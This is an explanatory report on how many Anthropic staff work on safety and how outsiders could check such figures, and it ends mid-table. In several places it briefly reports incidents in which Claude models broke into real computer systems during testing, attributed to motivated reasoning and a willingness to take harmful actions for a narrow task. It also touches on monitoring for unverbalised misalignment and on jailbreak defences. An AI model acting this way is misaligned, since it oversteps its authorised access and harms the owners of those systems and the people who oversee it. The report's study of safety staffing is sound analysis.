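# How many of Anthropic's staff work on safety, and how outsiders can check

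## What counts as working on safety at Anthropic?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. The siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei led the group and are now Anthropic's chief executive and president. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article drawing on interviews with former staff, reports that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take AI safety seriously enough.

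Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. That purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public.

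Anthropic's leaders warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but they are also building it. Dario Amodei calls this a "middle way". NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) quotes an essay in which he writes that refusing to build the technology leaves it to authoritarian powers, that building it too fast is reckless, and that Anthropic wants to show a company can be careful and still succeed commercially. A spokesperson told Nolan that Anthropic aims for a "race to the top on safety", in which AI companies compete on safety as they now do on capability. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* includes the same phrase in its list of seven company values.

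That argument depends on Anthropic doing more for safety than a rival would in its place. If it did only as much as everyone else, it would be one more competitor speeding up the race. This is why people want to know how many of its staff work on safety, and what fraction of the company they make up. The fraction is a crude measure because it reflects effort rather than results, and a small team with good ideas can achieve more than a large one. It is still useful as numerical evidence about a claim that is otherwise hard to assess.

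Outsiders have also become less willing to accept the claim on trust. On the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), joined a group of scientists, legal scholars and technology leaders in a public statement against the company's safety branding. In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), Daniela Amodei writes that she does not expect anyone to take the company's progress "on faith".

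### The teams

Anthropic spreads its safety work over several teams, and some of them do other things as well.

**Alignment** is the team closest to what most researchers mean by AI safety. Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on testing whether they do. Anthropic divides the team's work into training, and testing and oversight. The training work covers methods, environments and datasets that make Claude helpful, harmless and honest, and research into what sort of persona the assistant should have. The team's recent publications include an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems.

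**Interpretability** researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Anthropic calls this a foundation for safety, arguing that it is hard to reason about the safety of a neural network without knowing what happens inside it. The team hopes, for example, to catch a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. In one project, the researchers trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text.

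**Safeguards** handles misuse. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the team writes the rules on what customers may do with Claude, advises the people who train the model, and tests new models before release. For example, tests of a tool that lets Claude operate a computer showed that it could help spammers, so Anthropic built new detection methods before launching it. After a model's release, the team runs classifiers (models that flag rule-breaking during a conversation), closes accounts and investigates organized abuse. It includes engineers, data scientists, and specialists in policy, enforcement and threat intelligence. The team used to be called Trust & Safety, and both names appear in Anthropic's job notice *Software Engineer, Safeguards*. People disagree about whether all of its members should count as safety staff.

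**The Frontier Red Team** stress-tests models to learn the full extent of what they can do, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. A red team attacks its own side's systems to find weak points. Anthropic says the team's blog is about what frontier models mean for national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems. One study on the blog found that language models with the right toolkit could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines. In another project, Claude ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month.

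**Societal Impacts** studies how AI affects people, through usage data and interviews. Nearly 81,000 Claude users took part in its largest study. Anthropic says in *Societal Impacts* that it uses the findings to change Claude's behaviour, write new tests and improve its products.

**Public Policy** deals with governments. Anthropic lists its priorities as model safety and transparency, protections for electricity customers, infrastructure investment, export controls and democratic leadership in AI. A policy specialist who spends the week on electricity bills may be doing useful work, but few people would call it AI safety.

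Anthropic has published the least about its **security** group. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), an assessment of dangers from its own models, includes the security of model weights among the measures that block harm. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of Anthropic's protections, so guarding them is plainly a safety matter. But any large software company needs security engineers to guard customer data, and the same people may do both jobs.

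Anthropic has defined safety work differently at different times. Its *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, an undated statement from after July 2023, names six teams that drive research on safety, security and societal risks. In 2025 the company gave a shorter list to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, for its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey*. Anthropic's overview page, *Research*, covers five research teams.

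| Team | Statement after July 2023 | Survey answer, 2025 | Research overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | yes | yes | yes |
| Interpretability | yes | yes | yes |
| Safeguards (earlier Trust & Safety) | yes | yes | no |
| Frontier Red Team | no | yes | yes |
| Societal Impacts | yes | no | yes |
| Security | yes | no | no |
| Assurance | yes | no | no |
| Economic Research | no | no | yes |

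Only Alignment and Interpretability appear in all three lists. The differences may not mean much, because Anthropic wrote the lists for different purposes and ended the survey answer with "and more". Still, anyone who adds up the safety teams will get a different total depending on which list they use.

### The safety share

The safety share is a simple fraction:

S = N / D

The share of staff who work on safety is the number who do (N) divided by the total they are compared with (D). Nearly all the difficulty is in deciding whom to count in each.

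There are two common choices for N. The *narrow count* includes only researchers and engineers who work on alignment, interpretability and similar research on making advanced AI safe. The *broad count* adds staff in safeguards, security, policy and societal impacts, and others whose work relates to safety.

A still wider definition would count every employee, including recruiters and accountants. Anthropic calls itself "an AI safety and research company", and its statement of values makes safe and trustworthy systems a collective responsibility. Taken literally, this would make S 100 per cent whatever the company did, so the figure could not help anyone judge its priorities.

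The boundary of the narrow count is also unclear. The Frontier Red Team's work on dangerous capabilities looks like safety research by most definitions, and the Future of Life Institute includes such evaluations in its own. The office shop is harder to classify. Another research team works alongside Safeguards. Anthropic introduced it on the Alignment Science Blog and listed its topics as resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules), automated red teaming, and monitoring for "both model misuse and misalignment". Monitoring for misalignment clearly belongs in the narrow count, but a count that left out everyone connected with Safeguards would miss the people doing it.

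The usual choices for D are *all staff* and *technical staff*. Technical staff are the researchers and engineers; all staff also includes sales, support, finance, legal, recruiting and the rest. The share of all staff shows how much of the company works on safety. The share of technical staff is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how Anthropic splits its scientific talent between making models safer and making them more capable. Technical staff is always the smaller total, so it gives a larger share for the same N.

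A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 400 of them technical. Sixty of the technical staff do alignment and interpretability research. Another 90 people work in safeguards, security, policy and societal impacts, and 40 of them are researchers or engineers.

| Hypothetical company | Out of all staff (1,000) | Out of technical staff (400) |
|---|---|---|
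| Narrow count | 60 / 1,000 = 6% | 60 / 400 = 15% |
| Broad count | 150 / 1,000 = 15% | 100 / 400 = 25% |

So the same company on the same day can have a safety share of 6, 15 or 25 per cent, depending on the definition. Two of the definitions give 15 per cent, so two people could quote that figure and mean different groups of staff.

The bottom right cell excludes 50 of the 150 people in the broad count because they are not technical and the denominator is technical staff. The share is therefore 100 out of 400, or 25 per cent. Dividing all 150 by 400 would give 37.5 per cent, which is wrong because the numerator would include people who are not in the denominator.

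### People who do more than one job

So far, each person has counted as either working on safety or not, but some people split their time between safety and other work. This is usually handled by counting full-time equivalents (FTEs). Someone who spends all their working time on safety is 1 FTE, and someone who spends two days in five on it is 0.4. The numerator is the sum of these values.

In another invented case, a group has 30 engineers. Ten work on safety full time, and the other 20 belong to product teams and work on safety two days a week. Counting everyone who does any safety work gives 30, counting by primary team gives 10, and counting FTEs gives 10 + 20 × 0.4 = 18. All three counts are accurate, but the largest is three times the smallest.

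Anthropic has people like this. In its statement after July 2023, the company said that specialists outside its six listed teams were leading core parts of the work. Its example was a technical staff member, formerly a UK government official, who led testing of models for national security threats and was setting up a new team to do more of it. A count by team would have missed that person until the new team existed. Safeguards also hands the problems it finds to the "fine-tuning teams", which adjust Claude's behaviour in the later stages of training. An engineer on one of those teams might fix a harmful response one month and make Claude better at spreadsheets the next.

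Safety work can also be product work. Some alignment researchers shape Claude's persona, and a pleasant, honest assistant presumably sells better than an unpleasant one. An FTE count could in principle split these researchers' hours between safety and product, but even they might not be able to separate the two.

The Future of Life Institute tried to settle several of these points in advance. It asked each company for the approximate number of full-time-equivalent researchers and research engineers on each technical safety team. Companies were to count each person once, under their primary team, which prevents double counting but leaves out safety work by people whose main team is elsewhere. The institute also wanted companies to separate immediate product safety, such as jailbreak prevention and classifiers, from forward-looking research such as interpretability. Anthropic named four teams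 and linked to their pages but gave no headcount for any of them.

### What a testable claim needs

Outsiders can check a statement about the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety only if it specifies who counts as working on safety, which staff are included in the total, and the date of the count.

Any figure for the share of staff working on safety depends on the definition of safety work, the denominator and the date. The definition can be narrow or broad, and people who split their time can be counted in different ways. The date is the easiest to forget, but it can matter as much as the other two at a company that has grown past 5,000 employees in five years. Teams also change. Trust & Safety became Safeguards, Assurance no longer appears on the research pages, and Anthropic has moved the Frontier Red Team, Societal Impacts and Economic Research into a new body, the Anthropic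 Institute, under the co-founder Jack Clark. Someone comparing "the safety teams" across two years could mistake a reorganization for a change in effort.

Even the institute's careful question specified only two of the three. It defined the people to count and set the date as the time of each company's reply, but it left out the total to divide by. A complete answer from Anthropic would have supplied N, and outsiders would still have had to find D elsewhere. The first hypothetical company above could make a claim that outsiders could test by saying, for example, that on June 30, 60 of its 400 researchers and engineers had alignment or interpretability as their primary team.

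## What have Anthropic's leaders said about the share?

Anthropic's leaders have said much more about how important safety is to the company than about how many people work on it. The statements in the table below are remarks about priority, lists of teams and, since November 2026, one rough number for staff who are changing jobs inside the company. None includes a company-wide percentage or both of the numbers needed to calculate one. Someone at Anthropic may have quoted a figure in a podcast or in testimony, and if it came with a definition and a date, it would be more useful than everything in the table.

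### Priorities and teams

In 2025 Dario Amodei had a good opportunity to say what share of Anthropic's staff work on safety. Mike Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, told him that a cynic would dismiss Anthropic's talk of its mission as marketing, and asked for specific examples of how the mission showed in the company's product and strategy. Amodei gave four, none of them a staffing figure, in CFR's transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. The first was interpretability research. He said Anthropic had kept a team on it throughout, although the work had no commercial value for about four years. The others were constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow a set of principles; the decision to hold back the first version of Claude for roughly six months; and the company's responsible scaling policy, which requires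 stricter precautions as models become more dangerous.

Only the interpretability example is about staff. It is a fairly good example, because a company that cared only about revenue presumably wouldn't have paid for that team. But it would be equally good whether the team had five people or a hundred. Froman hadn't asked about headcount, so Amodei wasn't dodging the question.

Fortune quotes him as saying that "AI safety continues to be the highest-level focus". This describes safety's rank among priorities, not the share of staff who work on it. A company could rank safety first and still give it only 5 per cent of its staff because the work needed few people.

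The Future of Life Institute asked about headcount in its 2025 survey, and Anthropic named four teams, added "and more" and gave no numbers. This is the gap in the record least likely to be accidental, because the institute asked in writing and specified whom to count. Anthropic may have had an ordinary reason, such as not wanting to show rivals where its researchers work. Because of the words "and more", even an outsider who found the size of all four teams elsewhere would have only a minimum for what Anthropic regards as its safety staff, and couldn't tell how far below the true figure it was.

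The nearest thing to a policy on the share dates from 2023. In Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay on the company's reasons for existing, the company wrote that it expected its "approach and resource allocation" to adjust rapidly as it learned how hard the safety problem is. It described three scenarios:

- In the optimistic one, catastrophic failures are unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and the company might shift some effort towards helping policymakers.
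- In the intermediate one, its main job is to identify the risks, find safe ways to train powerful systems and spread them.
- In the pessimistic one, no safety technique can prevent serious or catastrophic harm, and Anthropic's job is to gather the evidence for that and raise the alarm.

For a "near-pessimistic" version, Anthropic raised the possibility of channelling its collective efforts into safety research and halting AI progress in the meantime.

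This amounts to a conditional promise that the harder the problem turns out to be, the larger the safety share should become, approaching the whole company near the pessimistic end. Outsiders could in principle test the direction. If they think the evidence since 2023 has made the problem look harder, they should expect the share to rise, and a fall would need explaining. But Anthropic gave no starting figure and didn't say how much the share would change, so it could keep the promise with a rise of half a percentage point.

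| Speaker and date | Wording | Numerator | Denominator | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | "resource allocation will rapidly adjust" | none | none | which resources, by how much, starting from where |
| Dario Amodei at CFR, 2025 | "we had a team working on this the whole time" | interpretability team, no size | none | how many people, in which year |
| Anthropic's answer to the Future of Life Institute, 2025 | "and more" | four named teams, no headcounts | none (the institute did not ask for one) | team sizes, and which other teams belong |
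| Dario Amodei in Fortune, undated | "AI safety continues to be the highest-level focus" | none | none | what "focus" means in people or money |
| Anthropic's description of itself, undated | "an AI safety and research company" | by implication, everyone | by implication, everyone | what would count as not working on safety |
| Dario Amodei, November 30, 2026, as reported by Constantin (see below) | "dozens of technical staff" moved; "More than 100 more are moving now" | people changing teams | none | exact numbers, split between teams, how long they will stay |

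Dario Amodei made every statement here that is attributed to a named person. Only the last row contains a number of people, and that is the number of staff who changed posts over some period. Calculating the safety share requires the number of staff in post on a given day.

### The reassignment of November 2026

The number comes from Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that proposed five principles for a federal law on frontier AI and then described steps Anthropic had taken towards them voluntarily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had recently moved dozens of technical staff out of its core capability teams, which make its models more able, and into alignment, security and safeguards work. More than 100 others were making the same move, including several of the company's most senior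 capability leads.

Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Amodei wrote that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that it mainly wanted time to improve the next model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduced Amodei's passage on the online forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will postpone the work further if it needs to.

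Anthropic made two other commitments alongside these. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers for misuse improve. It also will not use any model that advances the frontier in research aimed at improving later models until 14 days after training. This waiting period is an experiment, and Constantin says it may get longer.

The delay, the pause and the waiting period don't change the share of staff who work on safety. They are evidence of restraint, which may matter more than headcount. The delay doesn't set Anthropic apart from its main rival, however. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, reports that OpenAI's leaders published a post a few hours later saying they had taken a similar step with their own next flagship model. Deutscher mentions no transfer of staff at OpenAI.

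Several sources repeat the figure of "more than 100", but all of them got it from Amodei's essay, so the repetition adds no confirmation. The wording has also changed. Constantin writes of technical staff who are moving now, into three kinds of work. Deutscher writes of "engineers" whom Anthropic plans to reassign to "its safety team". RogerDearnaley, commenting under StanislavKrym's post, writes of "a significant number of researchers" going to alignment and safety work. Constantin's version is probably the best guide, because someone summarizing the essay is more likely to merge three kinds of work into one than to invent two extra, and because Anthropic has no single safety team.

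The destinations affect the count because security and safeguards staff belong in the broad count but mostly fall outside the narrow one. Anthropic had already named problems in two of the three areas that summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, attributed a set of incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during testing to a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

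#### How much 100 people change

Let m be the number of people who move, and take all staff as the denominator. The share is N / D before the move and (N + m) / D afterwards, so it has risen by m / D. With 100 people and a staff of 5,000:

100 / 5,000 = 0.02, or 2 percentage points

If "dozens" means at least 24, adding the earlier transfers brings the total to at least 124 people, or about 2.5 percentage points. Both results are approximate because Anthropic has somewhat more than 5,000 employees and "more than 100" has no upper limit.

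N has dropped out of the sum, so outsiders can work out the size of the rise without knowing the share it started from. But they can learn very little about the share from the rise. If the broad share was 3 per cent before the move, or 150 people, the transfer of 100 would take it to 5 per cent and make the safety staff two-thirds larger. If it was 20 per cent, or 1,000 people, the same transfer would take it to 22 per cent and make the safety staff a tenth larger. Both starting points are hypothetical, and Amodei's figure is consistent with either.

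The narrow count is more uncertain, because nobody outside the company knows how the 100 people divide between alignment, security and safeguards. The narrow share would rise by 2 points if all of them went to alignment research, and not at all if they all went to securing model weights. The result also depends on whether the share is measured against all staff or only technical staff. Everyone who is moving is technical, so if 2,000 of the 5,000 staff were technical (again a hypothetical number), the 100 people would be 5% of technical staff.

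Moving an employee from capability work to safety raises the safety share without changing the total headcount. Hiring a new person for safety raises the share slightly less, because the total grows too. The two differ more in how they affect the number of capability staff, as a hypothetical company shows.

| Hypothetical company | Safety staff | Capability staff | All staff | Safety share | Safety staff per capability worker |
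|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 0.50 |
| 100 people move from capability to safety | 600 | 900 | 5,000 | 12% | 0.67 |
| 100 new people join safety | 600 | 1,000 | 5,100 | 11.8% | 0.60 |
| 100 people move, and the company replaces them | 600 | 1,000 | 5,100 | 11.8% | 0.60 |

The last two rows are identical. If Anthropic fills the empty places on its capability teams, its headcounts will be the same as if it had hired 100 more safety staff, and it will not have sacrificed any capability staff overall. It might still benefit from moving experienced people to safety, since new hires would need months to learn the systems. Neither Constantin nor Deutscher reports whether the company will replace the staff who moved.

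#### What would show that it had happened

Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, asked whether anyone could tell the delay from safety-washing, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. The same suspicion applies to the staff. Some capability engineers may have time to spare between two big training runs, and lending them to the security team until January would barely disrupt the company's other work. A reassignment that ended when pretraining began would raise the share for about six weeks.

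Jacob Young replied that Amodei had made the announcement so publicly that someone inside would blow the whistle if it were a cover for racing ahead. That seems right if nobody had moved, because hundreds of colleagues would know. But whistleblowing is a much weaker safeguard against a loose definition of "moving". The word could include people who changed their reporting line and kept most of their old work, and an employee would be less likely to go to a journalist over that.

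Better evidence would start with headcounts by team from before and after the transfers, both using the same definition of a safety team. Anthropic would need to list transfers separately from new hires, or readers could mistake ordinary recruitment for reassignment. It would also need to say how many people the capability teams hired between the two counts. A third count some months into 2027 would show whether the transferred staff had stayed.

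Headcounts alone would still not show whether people's work had changed or only its label. An engineer who built training environments for coding tasks might build slightly different ones under an alignment manager. To rule that out, someone would have to look at what a sample of the 100 people did in a typical week before and after they moved. Embedded evaluators might be able to do this. Amodei writes in his essay that Anthropic has begun working with these outsiders, who have access to the company much as employees do. Deutscher reports that Amodei wants them across the industry because the public otherwise has little basis for trusting companies' own accounts of their safety. An evaluator with that access could check a list of 100 names in an afternoon, if the agreement with Anthropic covers staffing.

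Senior capability leads are the easiest staff for outsiders to track, because people at that level tend to have public profiles and be named on research papers. They may also be the most important to track, because moving someone who directs fifty others changes the work of more people than a headcount would show.

### The argument that everyone works on safety

There is a case against dividing Anthropic's staff this way at all. Anthropic describes safety as a collective responsibility, and its own writings contain most of the reasoning for taking that literally.

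Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety researchers need to work on frontier models because large models are qualitatively different from small ones. If so, the engineers who build large models make that research possible. Anthropic added that "doing safety research isn't enough" and that a company also needs the institutional knowledge to put the latest findings into real systems quickly. By that reasoning, the people who build products contribute to safety too.

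Amodei hopes for a race to the top, in which Anthropic's responsible practices attract staff and customers and so push rivals to adopt the same practices. He thinks this works better for a company in the lead. Staying in the lead takes money, so by this reasoning, staff who don't work directly on safety, such as salespeople and accountants, also help make AI safer.

Even within research, Anthropic defines safety work broadly. In 2023 it sorted its research projects into capabilities, alignment capabilities and alignment science. Alignment capabilities projects develop new methods for making models behave well, while alignment science projects try to understand those methods and find their limits. Alignment capabilities includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. RLHF also makes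 a model much easier to sell, and Anthropic acknowledged that people in AI safety often debate whether developing it "really" was safety research. "We believe that it was," the company wrote. It argued that later safety methods, including constitutional AI, had grown out of RLHF, that more honest models can help with alignment research, and that proof of commercial value may persuade other developers to invest in safety.

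These are serious reasons, and the general point is sound. A model's good behaviour comes out of the same training process as its usefulness, so a company that kept safety in a separate department and let everyone else ignore it could report a respectable share and still release dangerous models. Culture also matters. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for some responsible practice. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an often critical assessment, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with hiring for and building a relatively strong safety culture, though he still considers it inadequate.

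"Everyone works on safety" is hard to turn into a count because it can mean that everyone cares about safety, that everyone spends time on it, or that everyone's work makes AI safer in the end. A safety share measures time spent. Everyone could care about safety whatever the share is, because a person who joined out of concern about AI risk may spend every working hour making Claude faster.

The claim about results is harder to deal with, because people disagree about whether capability work at Anthropic helps or harms safety. The company thinks a better Claude gives it more influence over the industry, while its critics think a better Claude speeds up a dangerous race. Amodei concedes part of the critics' point when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Anyone counting capability engineers as safety staff would therefore first have to decide whether Anthropic's strategy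 works. But outsiders wanted the safety share as evidence about whether it works, and a percentage that assumes the answer can't provide that evidence.

Such a percentage would also stay at 100 even if Anthropic closed its interpretability team tomorrow and moved the researchers into sales.

Anthropic might make the weaker argument that much of its safety work happens outside the safety teams, so a count by team is too low. That is plausible, and the company could check it by asking a random sample of employees how they spent the previous month, then adding up the hours that meet a published definition of safety work. The result might be well above the named teams' share, but it would be below 100 per cent.

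Amodei's statements fit this weaker version better than the strong one. At CFR he chose interpretability as proof of commitment because it had earned nothing for years, which is a stricter standard than the one under which RLHF counts as safety work. The transfers of November 2026 make sense only if capability work and safety work are different jobs. Somebody at Anthropic must have decided which teams do which in order to know that more than 100 people were moving from one to the other. If Anthropic published that list with the number of people on every team, outsiders would have the numerator they lack, the number of safety staff.

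## How large are the alignment and interpretability teams?

Anthropic's web pages for its alignment and interpretability teams do not give headcounts. Most of the numbers available elsewhere count something related, such as job openings, temporary fellows or names on a paper. The closest thing to a full staff list covers one small research team in 2025, and it is debatable whether that team belongs to alignment.

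Even the safety team's original size is unclear. Nolan reports that Anthropic had an AI safety team before it had a product, and that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community. Some of those employees must have built models, so their backgrounds don't show how many worked on safety.

### Alignment

By November 2026 Anthropic had at least three alignment teams. That month it was taking applications for its Residency, a paid research placement for senior people from other technical fields. The possible mentors it listed included Sara Price, who leads Alignment Training; Ethan Perez, who leads Alignment Science; and Evan Hubinger, who leads Alignment Stress-Testing. If someone at Anthropic says in an interview that "the alignment team" has 40 people (an invented number), the figure could refer to any one of these teams or all of them together.

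Job titles in the press don't settle whether "alignment science" means one team or a whole field of work. In September 2026, Stanciuc wrote in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, but the Residency notice lists Perez as head of the team with that name. Anthropic may have reorganized in between, but more likely the term is used in both senses. A staff figure for "alignment science" would be ambiguous in the same way.

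Safeguards Research is a small team with a published staff list. Anthropic announced it after releasing Constitutional Classifiers, a defence against jailbreaks from early 2025, and named ten people, the leader Mrinank Sharma and nine then-current members. Anthropic didn't specify whether all ten were employees. Only part of their work concerned misalignment, so a count limited to misalignment staff might include all, some or none of them.

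Job ads can mislead readers about the size of these teams. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes "our team" as a quickly growing group that includes policy experts and business leaders. This description appears above the details of the job and refers to the whole company, so it is not evidence that Alignment Science itself was growing quickly.

The largest known change to the alignment team is the November 2026 reassignment. The team might have doubled in size or barely changed, depending on how many of the transferred staff joined it, so any headcount from before that month is out of date.

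### Interpretability

Traders Union's *Christopher Olah seeks research engineers for interpretability team at Anthropic*, an undated article about a social media post, reports that Olah was looking to hire about ten research engineers for the interpretability team. The jobs were for experienced machine learning infrastructure engineers, and applicants didn't need a background in interpretability.

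A research group that wants ten more infrastructure engineers at once is probably not tiny, because it needs people to supervise them and enough experiments for them to support. But the number of jobs isn't enough to estimate the group's size, since ten hires would double a team of ten but add only a tenth to a team of a hundred. Anthropic may also have hired more or fewer people than it planned, perhaps six or fifteen.

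*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, gives a rough idea of the interpretability team's size. It has 27 authors, according to the reference list in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a follow-up by the interpretability company Goodfire. Some of the 27 may have worked on other teams, and some members of the interpretability team may not have worked on the paper.

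Anthropic's research pages list about 50 posts under alignment and 35 under interpretability, but these counts can't replace a headcount because one post can take two people two weeks and another can take 27 people most of a year.

### Fellows and residents

Anthropic also brings in people to do safety research for a few months, mainly through the Anthropic Fellows Program, which gives engineers and researchers funding and a mentor. Applications for the first cohort were due by January 20, 2025, and Anthropic has since reported that more than 200 fellows have taken part.

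That is the biggest number connected with alignment research at Anthropic, and it would be easy to misuse. It is a running total of everyone who has ever been a fellow. The number present at any one time depends on how fast they arrive and how long they stay:

fellows present = arrivals per month × months each one stays

A total of 200 fellows could correspond to a fairly small group on any given day. Suppose they arrived at an even rate over 20 months, or ten a month, and stayed between six weeks and six months, as people do in Anthropic's Residency placements. The number present at once would then be between 10 × 1.5 = 15 and 10 × 6 = 60. The arrival rate and the lengths of stay are assumptions. Not all the fellows should be counted under alignment either, because Anthropic has expanded the program to mentors from a wider range of safety research.

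An estimate of how much safety research gets done should include fellows, because they do a good deal of it. More than 65 per cent of them, at least 130 people, have published work from their fellowship. But fellowships are temporary, so fellows should be left out when measuring how Anthropic divides its own staff. So should residents, whom Anthropic pays at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year and expects to continue in AI research "whether at Anthropic or elsewhere". Any percentage that counts fellows as safety staff must also count them in the total.

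Fellows are hard to tell apart from staff because the two groups publish together. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a June collection of early results from the interpretability team, includes a Fellows Program post by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson. *Circuit Tracing* also lists a Ben Thompson as an author, so staff and one or more fellows probably wrote the post together. Outside collaborators make staff even harder to identify. When Anthropic advertised the first cohort of fellows, it marked some of its example papers as coming from earlier collaborations between its mentors and external safety researchers.

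One fellowship project also gives a reason to care less about headcount. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents built from Claude Opus 4.8, each given one alignment failure to reduce, such as deception or sycophancy. An agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model with it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the model's scores on safety benchmarks to search for a better method. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help.

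Public benchmarks already measure these failures, so work on them is much easier to automate than work on problems where nobody knows how to score the answer. But if results like this carry over to more of the field, ten alignment researchers with a large computing budget could do more than fifty without one. Outsiders would then learn less each year from the absolute size of a safety team, though the ratio of safety to capability staff might still be informative, because capability teams can use agents too.

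### How reorganizations break the series

Outsiders can compare a team's size between two years only if its boundaries stayed the same, and the boundaries of Anthropic's teams have changed in several ways.

Alignment overlaps with training Claude, and engineers who fine-tune models do much of the same work as alignment staff under another name. If Anthropic moves some of these engineers into Alignment Training, the alignment headcount rises even if their tasks stay the same.

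The interpretability team's work has moved closer to alignment. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team's main focus used to be a long-term project to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year its priorities have shifted towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it harder to catch problems by reading their reasoning. The team now works on monitoring for misalignment that a model doesn't put into words, and on tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour.

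That includes investigating the incidents in which Claude broke into real computer systems. Anthropic features its assessment of those incidents on the alignment team's page, and Lindsey says the interpretability team has invested significantly in the same investigations. Anyone who estimated team sizes from projects could count those investigators twice.

Individual researchers also move between the teams. Trenton Bricken was an author of *Circuit Tracing*, but The Transmitter's undated profile, *Trenton Bricken*, places him on Alignment Science, where he works on getting Claude to audit models for misalignment automatically. He has probably moved from interpretability to alignment, which would change both teams' headcounts but not the narrow count.

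A hypothetical company shows the difference between the two kinds of move. Twenty fine-tuning engineers and five interpretability researchers join its alignment team on the same day and keep doing the same work.

| Hypothetical company | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 60 | 85 |
| Interpretability | 40 | 35 |
| Fine-tuning | 80 | 60 |
| Narrow count (alignment plus interpretability) | 100 | 120 |

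The company could now correctly announce that its alignment team had grown by more than 40 per cent, and a critic could correctly reply that interpretability had shrunk by an eighth, even though the amount of safety research had not changed. Adding the two teams together removes the effect of the five researchers but not of the twenty engineers. To correct for the engineers, the company would have to count hours of safety work wherever they occur, or recalculate the old figure using the new team boundaries, as firms do with their accounts after a merger.

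### Arrivals and departures

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew more attention than any staffing figure has. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc, Coxon thought their safety work was real but inadequate given the pressure the companies were under.

Coxon left over safety, but he wasn't on the alignment or interpretability team. Stanciuc calls him a pretraining researcher, and *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (Deutscher, 2026) also places him on the pretraining team. His departure therefore raised the share of staff who work on safety, because it reduced the total headcount but not the number of safety staff. At a company with 500 safety staff out of 5,000, the share would rise from 10 per cent to 500 / 4,999, or about 10.002 per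 cent. The change is far too small to matter, but it shows that a resignation in protest over safety can make the share look more reassuring.

Hubinger, giving his own view, agreed with Coxon about the danger. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. If he is right, Anthropic's 2023 promise to match its resources to the difficulty of the problem implies that the alignment team should be growing. The November transfers are consistent with that.

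New hires can be just as hard to classify. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced leaving the grantmaking organization to help design Claude's character and constitution, starting in mid-November 2025. Anthropic lists research on Claude's persona under alignment, so Carlsmith seems to belong in that team's count. But the announcement doesn't name a team, and a strict count of researchers and engineers might exclude someone whose main task is to work out what Claude's values should be.

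Outsiders also can't work out a headcount by adding up such announcements, because most engineers join or leave a research team without anyone writing about it. The known cases are people who chose to explain themselves in public, such as Coxon, whose posts had millions of views, and Carlsmith, who has a large readership.

### The best available figures

| Group | Best available figure | Date | Whom it covers | Weakest assumption |
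|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (at least three teams) | no range; no headcount on the team's page | November 2026 | – | – |
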